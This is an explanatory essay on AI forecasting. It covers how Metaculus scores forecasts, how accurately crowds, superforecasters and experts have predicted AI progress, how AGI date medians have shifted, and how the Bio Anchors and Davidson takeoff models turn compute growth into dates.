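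On date and numeric questions, the score depends on the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the correct value, so a near miss earns no extra credit. Someone who put nearly all their probability on 2028 does as badly if the event happens in January 2029 as if it happens in 2060. Many users told Metaculus this was odd, but a survey showed no clear preference for the alternative, and Metaculus kept the rule.

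The Peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the question. It is the average difference between her log score and the others', multiplied by 100. Metaculus has an example with three people, Alex, Bailey and Cedar, and a question that resolves Yes. On a day when all three have a forecast standing, the full scores are:

| | Forecast | Log score | Baseline score | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
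| Alex | 80% | −0.22 | +68 | +83.7 |
| Bailey | 60% | −0.51 | +26 | +40.5 |
| Cedar | 20% | −1.61 | −132 | −124.2 |

Alex's log score is 0.29 better than Bailey's and 1.39 better than Cedar's. These differences average 0.837, or 83.7 points. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, so when one person's score rises, other people's scores must fall. An older measure, the Relative score, compared people with the Community Prediction. Most people scored worse than it, and many found this demoralizing.

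Since March 2024, Metaculus has ranked tournament entrants by the sum of their Peer scores and divided the prize money in proportion to the square of that sum. An entrant with twice as many points as another gets four times the money, which is a strong reason to forecast early and on every question.

### Scores over time

A question can stay open for months or years, and Metaculus averages the score over every moment between the opening and the scheduled close. Suppose a question is open for five days. A forecaster skips the first day, says 40% on the second and 70% on the third, keeps it there on the fourth and raises it to 80% on the fifth. If the answer is Yes, her daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, and her final score is their average, +27.

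Averaging scores over time encourages people to update, so readers get a current figure. It also makes forecasting a chore, and a person with good judgment but no spare time can score badly. A spot score instead counts only the forecast standing at a chosen moment. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* similarly uses the forecasts standing on January 17 to decide the ranking and the $10,000 in prizes. Later updates count only on Metaculus's own leaderboards. Tournaments often hide the Community Prediction for longer than usual, because entrants could otherwise get decent scores by copying it.

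When a question resolves early, Metaculus fills the remaining time with zeros, which it calls truncation. Without these zeros, forecasters could raise their average score by exaggerating the chance of an early resolution. In Metaculus's example, Alex has a 20% chance of failing a review this week and losing their job immediately, and otherwise a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. The honest forecast is therefore 24% this week and 5% afterwards. If Metaculus averaged only over the time until the answer was known, Alex could instead forecast 99% this week and 5% afterwards. If Alex lost the job this week, only the 99% forecast would count, and if not, it would be just one week of 52 in the average. The exaggerated forecast would score +68 on average, compared with +36 for the honest one. With the zeros, the honest forecast scores +56 on average and the exaggerated one +48.

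### A question that closes in 2200

Truncation could leave even perfect forecasters with low scores on the weakly general AI question. If the question resolved in April 2027, the median forecast in August 2025, about 7.2 of its 180 years would count, or 4%. The highest score Metaculus allows on a date question is +183, so a forecaster who gave a perfect answer on the first day and never changed it would receive about +7. Someone who joined in October 2026 with the same answer would receive about half a point.

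No special rule seems to help the forecasters. The question's text has no scoring clause of its own. Metaculus couldn't close it retroactively under its own rules, which allow this only if the timing of an event has no bearing on the answer, and here the timing is the answer. The page lists a spot-scoring time of January 20, 2020, two days after the question opened, so a spot score would exclude every forecast made since large chatbots appeared.

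Forecasters wait even longer for medals. Under Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, a question belongs to the shortest medal period that includes its scheduled closing date, even if it closes early. On a literal reading, the weakly general AI question can't contribute to an accuracy medal before about 2200. The rule avoids judging forecasters on only the questions that resolve early. If ten five-year questions each have a 50% chance of resolving Yes this week and otherwise resolve No at the end, an optimist who says 99% on all of them will score very well next week, when only the Yes answers are in, and very badly after five years.

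Metaculus will be able to check and score this forecast, which defenders of aggregate forecasts often cite as a strength, but the score gives people almost no reason to work on it. Those who do are probably curious or want to be useful. Questions that close within a year or two don't have this problem, which is a reason to ask about near-term AI progress even for someone who cares mainly about the long run.

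### What earns no points?

The accuracy scores don't measure the reasoning behind a forecast, and a forecaster who shares hers can lose her lead. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) argues that altruistic people who share what they know help less altruistic people who don't, and that over time the second group rises to the top. Among the ten leading forecasters on Metaculus, the paper found one who commented on 60% of the questions they forecast. The other nine commented on at most 21%, and three of them on fewer than 6%. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, since writing comments also takes time, and the paper has no comparison with people who had nothing to lose by sharing. Metaculus now gives separate medals for comments, based on upvotes. Sharing doesn't hurt a forecaster's Baseline score, which doesn't depend on how others do, but it can hurt her Peer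 score, which does depend on that and decides the tournament prizes.

The scoring also does little to reward depth on a single question. In 2022 Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25%, and a reader asked why Metaculus showed only 2 to 2.5%. Eli Lifland, a member of the group, replied that he gives Metaculus's forecasts on AI little weight, mainly because the site encourages very shallow forecasts on a great many questions. He guessed that fewer than 20% of those who forecast on AI there had done work equivalent to reading Joseph Carlsmith's long report on the risk from power-seeking AI. His second reason was that the Community Prediction includes anyone who opens an account, not just a select group of high performers.

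Metaculus has since answered part of the first complaint. In late 2023 it introduced a leaderboard for average Peer scores, which it says recognizes people who make deeply researched predictions on relatively few questions. When Metaculus tried ranking people by their plain average, the winners had forecast on fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. It now divides each forecaster's total score by the number of full questions' worth of forecasting they did, or by 30 if they did less than that. Someone who spends a year on a single AI question and earns a Peer score of +60 therefore gets a leaderboard score of +2.

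The near tie between the Community Prediction and the skill-weighted Metaculus Prediction is some evidence against Lifland's second reason, because it suggests that including every forecaster reduces accuracy only a little. But most of that evidence comes from questions that resolve within a few years, where a quick look at the base rate may work almost as well as a month of reading. A quick look may not be enough for a question about whether advanced AI will escape human control. Lifland's 20% was only a guess, and he warned readers not to overestimate the precision of his own group's numbers. His point about incentives is better supported, because the Baseline leaderboard and the tournament rankings both add up points across questions, which still rewards forecasting on more of them.

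The scoring rule stops being proper if a disaster leaves nobody to apply it. Suppose the question is whether AI will kill everyone before 2100. A forecaster who gives this a probability p can collect points only if the answer is No, and then her Baseline score is 100 × (1 + log₂(1 − p)), which is highest when p is as low as possible. If she believes the risk is 20%, an honest forecast scores +68, while a forecast of 0.1% scores nearly +100. This probably distorts the forecasts very little, since hardly anyone chooses an answer today for the sake of points in 2100, but the score also gives forecasters no reason to be careful.

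### Predicting the other forecasters

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues that tournaments are poorly suited to such questions because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find. It suggests also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to do this. In its simplest form, two teams answer the same question separately, and the organizers reward each team for coming close to the other's answer. The organizers can give the rewards the same week, even if the question is about 2100. Since neither team knows what the other will say, they need a common target. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if each team expects the other to try to be accurate, the natural target is the most accurate answer.

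Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions that resolved, so they could check the answers. They randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, to a proper scoring rule based on the actual outcomes, or to a control group. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, reports that people under reciprocal scoring spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those under the proper rule.

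The review also points out that the experiment didn't quite test reciprocal scoring, in which two teams predict each other's forecasts. Participants instead predicted the forecasts of separately recruited superforecasters, which were a fixed and very good target. A second study did use two teams of experienced forecasters, who predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. But nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy that a government didn't adopt, so agreement between the teams couldn't show that either was right.

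Reciprocal scoring rewards agreement between teams, and two teams with the same blind spots can agree on a mistake. Suppose a forecaster has spent three months on a causal model and believes that the risk of a catastrophe is 20%, but expects the other team to have read the usual articles and settled on 3%. Her best answer under reciprocal scoring is 3%. Her model would improve her score only if she could persuade the other team first, and she can't do that while the rules keep the teams apart.

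## How accurate have crowds and experts been about AI?

By 2023, enough of Metaculus's AI questions had resolved for people to argue about the results. One outside analysis put the Community Prediction's Brier score on yes-or-no questions about AI at 0.237 and called this close to chance (0.25). Metaculus objected that the analysis covered only a small part of the record, and published its own study of all 152 AI questions that had resolved. The study covered 64 yes-or-no questions, with about 10,500 forecasts from 2,052 people, and 88 questions about dates and quantities, with about 13,700 forecasts from 1,114 people. Lower scores are better:

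| | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Dates and quantities (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction (weighted by skill) | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed forecast | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) averages the Brier scores of many yes-or-no forecasts taken from a forecaster's curve, one for each statement of the form "the answer will be at most x". It therefore gives credit for a near miss, unlike the log-based rule that Metaculus uses for its rankings. The uninformed forecast is 50% in the first column and a flat curve over the permitted range in the second.

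Metaculus defends the crowd's Brier score of 0.207 by arguing that even perfect forecasters score poorly on hard questions. If an event has probability p and a forecaster says p, her expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which is 0.207 when p is 29% or 71% and worse in between. But 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question, is a low bar. If 30% of the questions resolved Yes, someone who knew only that and answered 30% to all of them would score 0.21. Metaculus didn't compare the crowd with a base rate of this kind, so the crowd's result may reflect little more than the knowledge that most proposed events don't happen.

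With only 64 questions, luck can also affect the score a lot. Metaculus simulated outcomes in which each question resolved Yes with exactly the probability the crowd had given it. The crowd was perfectly calibrated in this simulation, yet it still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Metaculus correctly concluded that perfect calibration can't be ruled out, but 64 questions are too few to demonstrate it.

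The simulation also treated the questions as independent, and questions about AI aren't. An unexpectedly good chatbot can change the answers to questions about exam scores, investment and legislation all at once. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. For a calibrated forecaster who says 29% every time, the score on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.19. With 64 independent questions, the standard error of the average is 0.19/√64, or 0.024, and the gap between 0.207 and 0.25 is 1.8 standard errors. If the scores on any two questions have a correlation of just 0.05, the 64 questions hold only as much information as

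64 / (1 + 63 × 0.05) ≈ 15

independent ones. The standard error then doubles to about 0.05, which is more than the gap.

The evidence from dates and quantities is stronger. When Metaculus resampled those questions, the crowd fell back to the uninformed score less than 0.1% of the time. (A flat curve is easy to beat, though, if the question's author chose a range much wider than anybody's expectations.)

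Crowds have done worse on AI than on other subjects. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that analyzed a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, notes that the scores in Metaculus's study were worse than the site's average. The Community Prediction scored 0.207, almost twice its score on all questions that resolved in 2021 (higher is worse). Metaculus suspects that AI questions are intrinsically harder.

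### The Persuasion Tournament

A Brier score doesn't show whether forecasters expected too much of AI or too little. The first clear evidence on this came from benchmarks. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned forecasts on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he recalls that the first year's results landed in the far upper tail of the forecasters' distributions, and that he and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress.

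A larger test began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months they forecast AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

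| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the probability of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts', which would favor the experts' view of AI by 65 to 1. But all four depend on how quickly language models improve, so it is safer to count them as one large surprise than as four. If that one cause decided everything, the joint probability could be as high as each group's lowest single figure, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, and the evidence would favor the experts by less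 than 4 to 1.

The experts' advantage also disappears outside AI. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. A general tendency to expect more from technology would explain why the experts did better on AI and worse on climate. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

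Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters couldn't beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains this partly by the questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it was only weakly better than assuming no change, and the institute found no sign that it beat the trend line. This is awkward for both sides of the argument about models, because a trend line is about the simplest explicit model there is, but it is not a causal one.

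### The expert panel

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that asking the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

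In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

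One reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so each is worth almost seven points. The median forecast for 2026 was equivalent to about two solved problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 solved two that no AI had solved before. The forecast was still much too low, but AI ability improved less than the rise in the score suggests.

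The research organization METR measures the time horizons of AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task that a system completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When the panel's survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) puts the median forecast for the longest horizon by the end of the year at 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

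The experts' median forecast implied that the record would double about every seven months, but it doubled in less than three. The rise seems sudden partly because METR publishes its measurements some time after a model has acquired the ability. The question counts the best result up to December 31, so the public's median is already too low, and the other two medians will also be too low if any model adds another 25 minutes to the record by then.

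The panel's failure on LiveCodeBench Pro is harder to excuse than the 2022 tournament's, because the panelists had a warning. The institute had reported in September 2025 that experts and superforecasters had underestimated benchmark progress, and two months later the median expert underestimated it again.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Forecasters have a mixed record on AI and have not always underestimated it. In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, Charles Dillon looked at 16 numeric questions with obvious implications for how fast or how safely AI was developing. Eight resolved on the faster or less safe side of Metaculus's prediction, and eight on the other side. He left out questions about when an event would happen, because the first of these to resolve are the ones where the event came early.

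The best test of direction is a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress for 2025. The AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments, recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so if any group was going to be too fast, it was this one. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts with the results:

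| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
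| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Respondents expected faster change than occurred in SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern, and slower change than occurred in Cybench scores, OSWorld scores and revenue. They were close to right on the other two measures. The revenue error is the most surprising. Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, as it had been. Even from a corrected starting point of $6.4 billion, tripling gives only $19 billion.

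The combined forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but only because two errors happened to cancel out. During the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the record from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. The researcher who wrote the analysis also overestimated the result, expecting a score well above 50% and thinking 75% not unreasonable.

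Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These ranges contained the answer 81% of the time on average for the five benchmarks, but only 58% of the time for revenue and 73% for public concern. Epoch AI thinks forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from for real-world effects than for test scores, which would make forecasts least reliable on the questions that matter most to people outside the field.

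### The AGI dates

Nobody can score the best-known AI forecasts yet, but we can see how they have moved. In July 2023, the Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) put the median for Metaculus's weakly general AI question at January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast of early 2020. Saved copies of this question's page and of the one with stricter criteria show what happened next:

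| Date of copy | Weakly general AI | Stricter question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | January 2026 | | Lifeboat Foundation |
| December 2024 | | January 2032 | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | | Anthony |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | | Anthony |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
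| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus's list of AGI questions |

An undated copy of Metaculus's list gives earlier medians, September 3, 2027 for weakly general AI and November 8, 2030 for the stricter question. The copy must date from after May 15, 2026, because it shows the result of a question about Italian gas storage on that day. It also gives a 25% chance of weakly general AI by September 23, 2026. In the copies from July and August 2025, the 25% date was four to five months away, and a similar gap would place the undated copy in about May 2026. If that guess is right, both medians then moved later, the stricter one by almost two years in about two months.

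Forecasts in surveys of AI researchers have also moved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists a median AGI date of 2061 from a survey published in 2018 and 2047 from one conducted in 2023. The review leaves open whether the change reflects real updating or an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years in the future. The 2047 median fits that habit, but the 2061 median was more than 40 years away when it appeared.

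### When does a moving date count against forecasters?

In the 36 months from July 2023 to July 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved 31 months later. Forecasters seem to have repeatedly and wrongly predicted that it was about two years away.

A forecaster's median date can keep moving later without her having made a mistake. Suppose that in July 2023 she thought success was equally likely in every month until it came, with a 50% chance of it happening within two and a half years. Each month without success would move her median a month later, so by July 2026 it would be January 2029, five months later than the crowd's actual median. Yet from the start she would have given a 2^(−3/2.5), or 44%, chance that the question would still be open after three years. The missed date of January 2026 is only weak evidence against the crowd, which gave it no more than even odds. The question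 may also be open partly because nobody has run the required tests on a single system.

A median can also move without anyone changing their mind. Between the December 2024 and February 2025 copies, 62 people joined the stricter question. As the newest forecasters, they could hold more than half of the total weight. The median's shift from 2032 to 2030 may have come mostly from a change in who was forecasting.

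Following the probability that an event happens by a fixed date is more informative. A forecaster who expects her probability to be higher next month should raise it now, so her changes should be unpredictable, and upward and downward moves should balance over many questions. If her probability starts at p, the squares of all her later changes should also add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time the answer is known. Someone who keeps swinging between 30% and 70% soon exceeds this total and is reacting to noise.

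The four copies of the stricter question allow a rough check of whether the forecasts moved too much. Interpolating between the quartiles and medians gives a probability of general AI by April 2030 of about 40% in December 2024, 50% in February 2025, 33% in October 2025 and 44% in the undated copy. The squares of these changes add up to 0.05, compared with an allowance of 0.24 for the whole period until the answer is known. Four copies miss any swings in between, so the forecasts may still have moved too much, but the copies do show that a headline date can jump by three years while the underlying probabilities move much less.

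Repeated errors in the same direction reflect worse on forecasters than isolated ones. Steinhardt's forecasters, the 2022 tournament and the expert panel all underestimated progress on benchmarks, and the panel did so after the institute had published the earlier error. The median forecast date for weakly general AI moved 25 years earlier between 2020 and 2023, which fits this pattern. How badly that shift reflects on the early forecasters depends on how much probability they gave to rapid progress, which the median alone doesn't show.

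### From one year to ten

Even the best forecasters are less accurate about events further in the future. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. That is an advantage of eight months, while the long-range AI questions look decades ahead. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median of 2060 for the arrival of advanced AI, and experts gave 2046. In the 2026 panel, which used a different definition, superforecasters gave 2047 and experts gave 2050.

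So far, we can't tell which of these dates to believe by looking at who did best on short-term questions that have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute divided the tournament's participants into quarters by accuracy and found no significant relation between accuracy and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. Epoch AI compared the survey respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The second group scored slightly better on the benchmark questions, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

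People can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, who expects it to take several decades. A crucial difference between them is how closely they think benchmark progress tracks progress towards AGI. A one-year benchmark forecast can test whether someone is right about the current rate of improvement, but not whether that rate will last or how high a score has to be before AI can do a researcher's job.

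The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, eight years after people answered them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favor the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favor the superforecasters only slightly, because they gave that outcome 99% and the experts 91%.

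## How does a causal model produce a date for advanced AI?

The toy model in the first section produced a date from the growth of effective compute and an invented distance, a factor of 1,000. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to use biology to estimate the real distance.

Cotra's draft report, which most people call Bio Anchors, runs to more than 200 pages with its appendices. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, the report has likely had a major influence on AI safety researchers, although probably few of them have read all of it. When Cotra announced it in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that she had worked mostly on the structure and that the numbers were still "very much in flux".

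The report is about "transformative AI". In AXRP's 2021 podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra explained that she meant a single trained model that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did if people ran copies of it everywhere. The model need not be AGI.

### How much computation would it take?

Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* describes training an AI model as a huge amount of trial and error. Bigger models and harder tasks require more computation, which researchers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

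Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, calculates the requirement for a transformative model as a product. In simplified form it is

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the computation that the model performs in a "subjective second", roughly the amount of thinking that a person does in a second. Cotra starts from the human brain, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and multiplies by ten because the designs of 2020 seemed cruder than the brain's. N is the number of training examples. It depends on the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, which she puts at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. H is the "effective horizon length", or how much subjective time has to pass in each example before it shows whether the model did well. (This is a property of the training, unlike the time horizons that METR measures.)

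For a model that learns to answer customer service calls, Cotra thinks H would be much shorter than the few minutes a call lasts, because one can usually judge a reply before the call ends. Learning to run a company might need examples that last for months. Assuming one example per parameter, which is close to what her formula implies, training takes 10¹⁶ × 1 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, if each example lasts a second, and about 10³⁸ FLOP if each lasts a year.

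Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty, so she included three versions of the calculation. She added three hypotheses that rest on other biological quantities, and gave each of the six a weight:

| Hypothesis | What sets the requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a human brain performs while a person grows up | 5% |
| Short horizon | A roughly brain-sized network with examples of seconds or minutes (median about 10³¹ FLOP) | 20% |
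| Genome | A model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The same network with examples of hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network with examples of months or years (median about 10³⁸ FLOP) | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation in all nervous systems since the first animals with neurons (about 10⁴¹ FLOP) | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution hypothesis | 10% |

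For the evolution figure, Cotra assumes that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, which performs perhaps 10⁴ FLOP a second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they would have performed 10²⁵ FLOP a second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds. She says she spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other.

Cotra reasons that if 10²³ FLOP were enough to train advanced AI, some company would already have done it. She therefore rules out amounts below that level and lowers the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷ FLOP. This removes about 30% of the probability distribution for the lifetime hypothesis and 10% of the one for the short-horizon hypothesis.

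### From a requirement to a probability for each year

These requirements assume the algorithms of 2020. To turn them into dates, Cotra asks for each year whether a developer could afford the training run:

S × C × A ≥ R

Here S is what a developer will spend on one run, C is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, A is how many times more efficient algorithms have become since 2020, and R is the requirement from the table. S, C and A each have a projected value for each year, while R is a probability distribution. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of that distribution below that year's S × C × A.

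For example, in the year when S × C × A reaches 10³¹, about half of the short-horizon distribution lies below that value, which adds 10 percentage points to the total. The lifetime hypothesis adds most of its 5 points, and each of the other hypotheses adds the part of its lower tail that lies below 10³¹. S × C × A is higher the next year, so each hypothesis adds slightly more.

In *Biological Anchors*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives Cotra's results as a 10% chance of advanced AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. (Other summaries put the median at 2050 or 2053.) The probability can't exceed 90% this century, because Cotra assumes that if advanced AI needs more computation than the evolution hypothesis estimates, nobody will have enough before 2100.

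### When AI speeds up research

In Bio Anchors, algorithms improve at a rate that doesn't depend on what AI can do. Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, published a model in 2023 that drops this assumption. In his model, AI first takes over a small share of the economy's tasks, including some of the research on chips and algorithms. Investors pay for larger training runs because AI has become useful. Research also goes faster, so the next systems take over more tasks.

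A simplified calculation shows why most of the speedup from automating research comes late. If AI does a share f of researchers' tasks at almost no cost, and the researchers spend all their time on the rest, research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Automating 20% of the tasks therefore makes research only 25% faster, while automating 90% makes it ten times as fast.

The model's central quantity is the gap in effective compute between an AI that can do some of the work and one that can do all of it. According to *Takeoff speeds update*, John Crox's 2025 report card on the model, Davidson's central estimate is that AI needs 100 times more effective compute to go from doing 1% of tasks to 20%, and another 10,000 times more to go from 20% to 100%. Davidson based the size of the gap on seven considerations, including how animals' behavior changes with brain size. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on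 Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expected AI to go from doing 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within a year after that.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Alexander says that the new calculations moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox gives Davidson's original date as about 2040, for an AI that could do every job in the economy. Either way, adding the effect of AI on research brought the date forward by roughly a decade.

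### Which numbers move the date?

By 2026 most forecasters expected AGI sooner than either model did. Alexander says current estimates range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and he attributes the difference mainly to growth rates. By his figures, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. He gets the actual rate by multiplying 3.6-fold growth in computation by a 3.0-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, so 3.6 is both the old total and one part of the new one. Crox gives different totals in the report card, about 2.5-fold a year for the original model and about 12-fold for the measured trend, with physical computation growing four- to fivefold and algorithmic efficiency threefold.

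Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10¹². At a constant growth rate g, closing it takes ln 10¹² / ln g years:

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Years needed | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | Old model, according to Crox | 30.2 | 2050 |
| 3.6x | Old models, according to Alexander | 21.6 | 2042 |
| 10.7x | Measured trend, according to Alexander | 11.7 | 2032 |
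| 12x | Measured trend, according to Crox | 11.1 | 2031 |

The two measured rates give almost the same date, but the two old ones differ by eight years. Crox's rate of 2.5 reproduces Cotra's median of about 2050, so it probably better summarizes what she expected over the long run. None of these rates can last indefinitely. Crox thinks spending can keep growing at its current pace only until around 2030, when the leading companies would each be approaching $1 trillion in spending.

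An error in the growth rate shifts the date much more than an equally large error in the requirement. At 3.6x a year, doubling the requirement delays the date by about six months. Doubling the growth rate to 7.2x brings it forward by more than seven years, because the error compounds every year.

When a model multiplies several guesses, the size of the total error depends on how the individual errors combine. Suppose a forecaster multiplies five factors and is wrong about each by a factor of 2, equally likely to be too high or too low. Independent errors partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale they add like the steps of a random walk, so the typical total error is 2^√5, or about 4.7x. If all five errors point the same way, the total is 2⁵, or 32x. Independent errors do this only one time in sixteen, but a cautious forecaster may well shade every guess in the same direction. Even a 32-fold error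 in the requirement would move the date by less than three years at 3.6x annual growth.

But the distance is uncertain by far more than a factor of 32. Cotra's short- and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, a difference of nearly 13 years at 3.6x growth a year and almost 7 years at 10.7x. By this arithmetic, the choice between horizons matters quite a lot, although Alexander writes that it barely registers next to algorithmic progress.

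### How algorithmic progress went wrong

Cotra said in her report that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress of her model's four main components. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which measured how much computation later programs needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less, an improvement of about 1.7x a year.

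Cotra then assumed a slower rate than this, arguing that researchers can optimize directly for a simple benchmark but not for a transformative model, because none existed. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. By Alexander's figures, her rate was about 1.3x a year, while the measured rate for leading AI systems was 3.0x. Over ten years, this error alone compounds to a factor of more than 4,000.

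Her caution accounts for a bit less than half of the error. With the other old rates unchanged, a rate of 1.7x would have closed the gap in about 18 years instead of 21.6, and 3.0x would have closed it in 13. The rest of the error came from the study. Alexander explains that measured algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for a task like AlexNet's, but many remained at the frontier.

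Cotra had little other evidence. A later discussion on Astral Codex Ten defends her on the grounds that no other study of algorithmic progress existed at the time, which is almost right, though she does mention one from 2013. She chose not to examine it in detail because it mostly predates the deep-learning boom, and by a colleague's account it pointed to a similar or slightly slower rate. A more thorough search would probably not have prevented her error, although a wider range might have.

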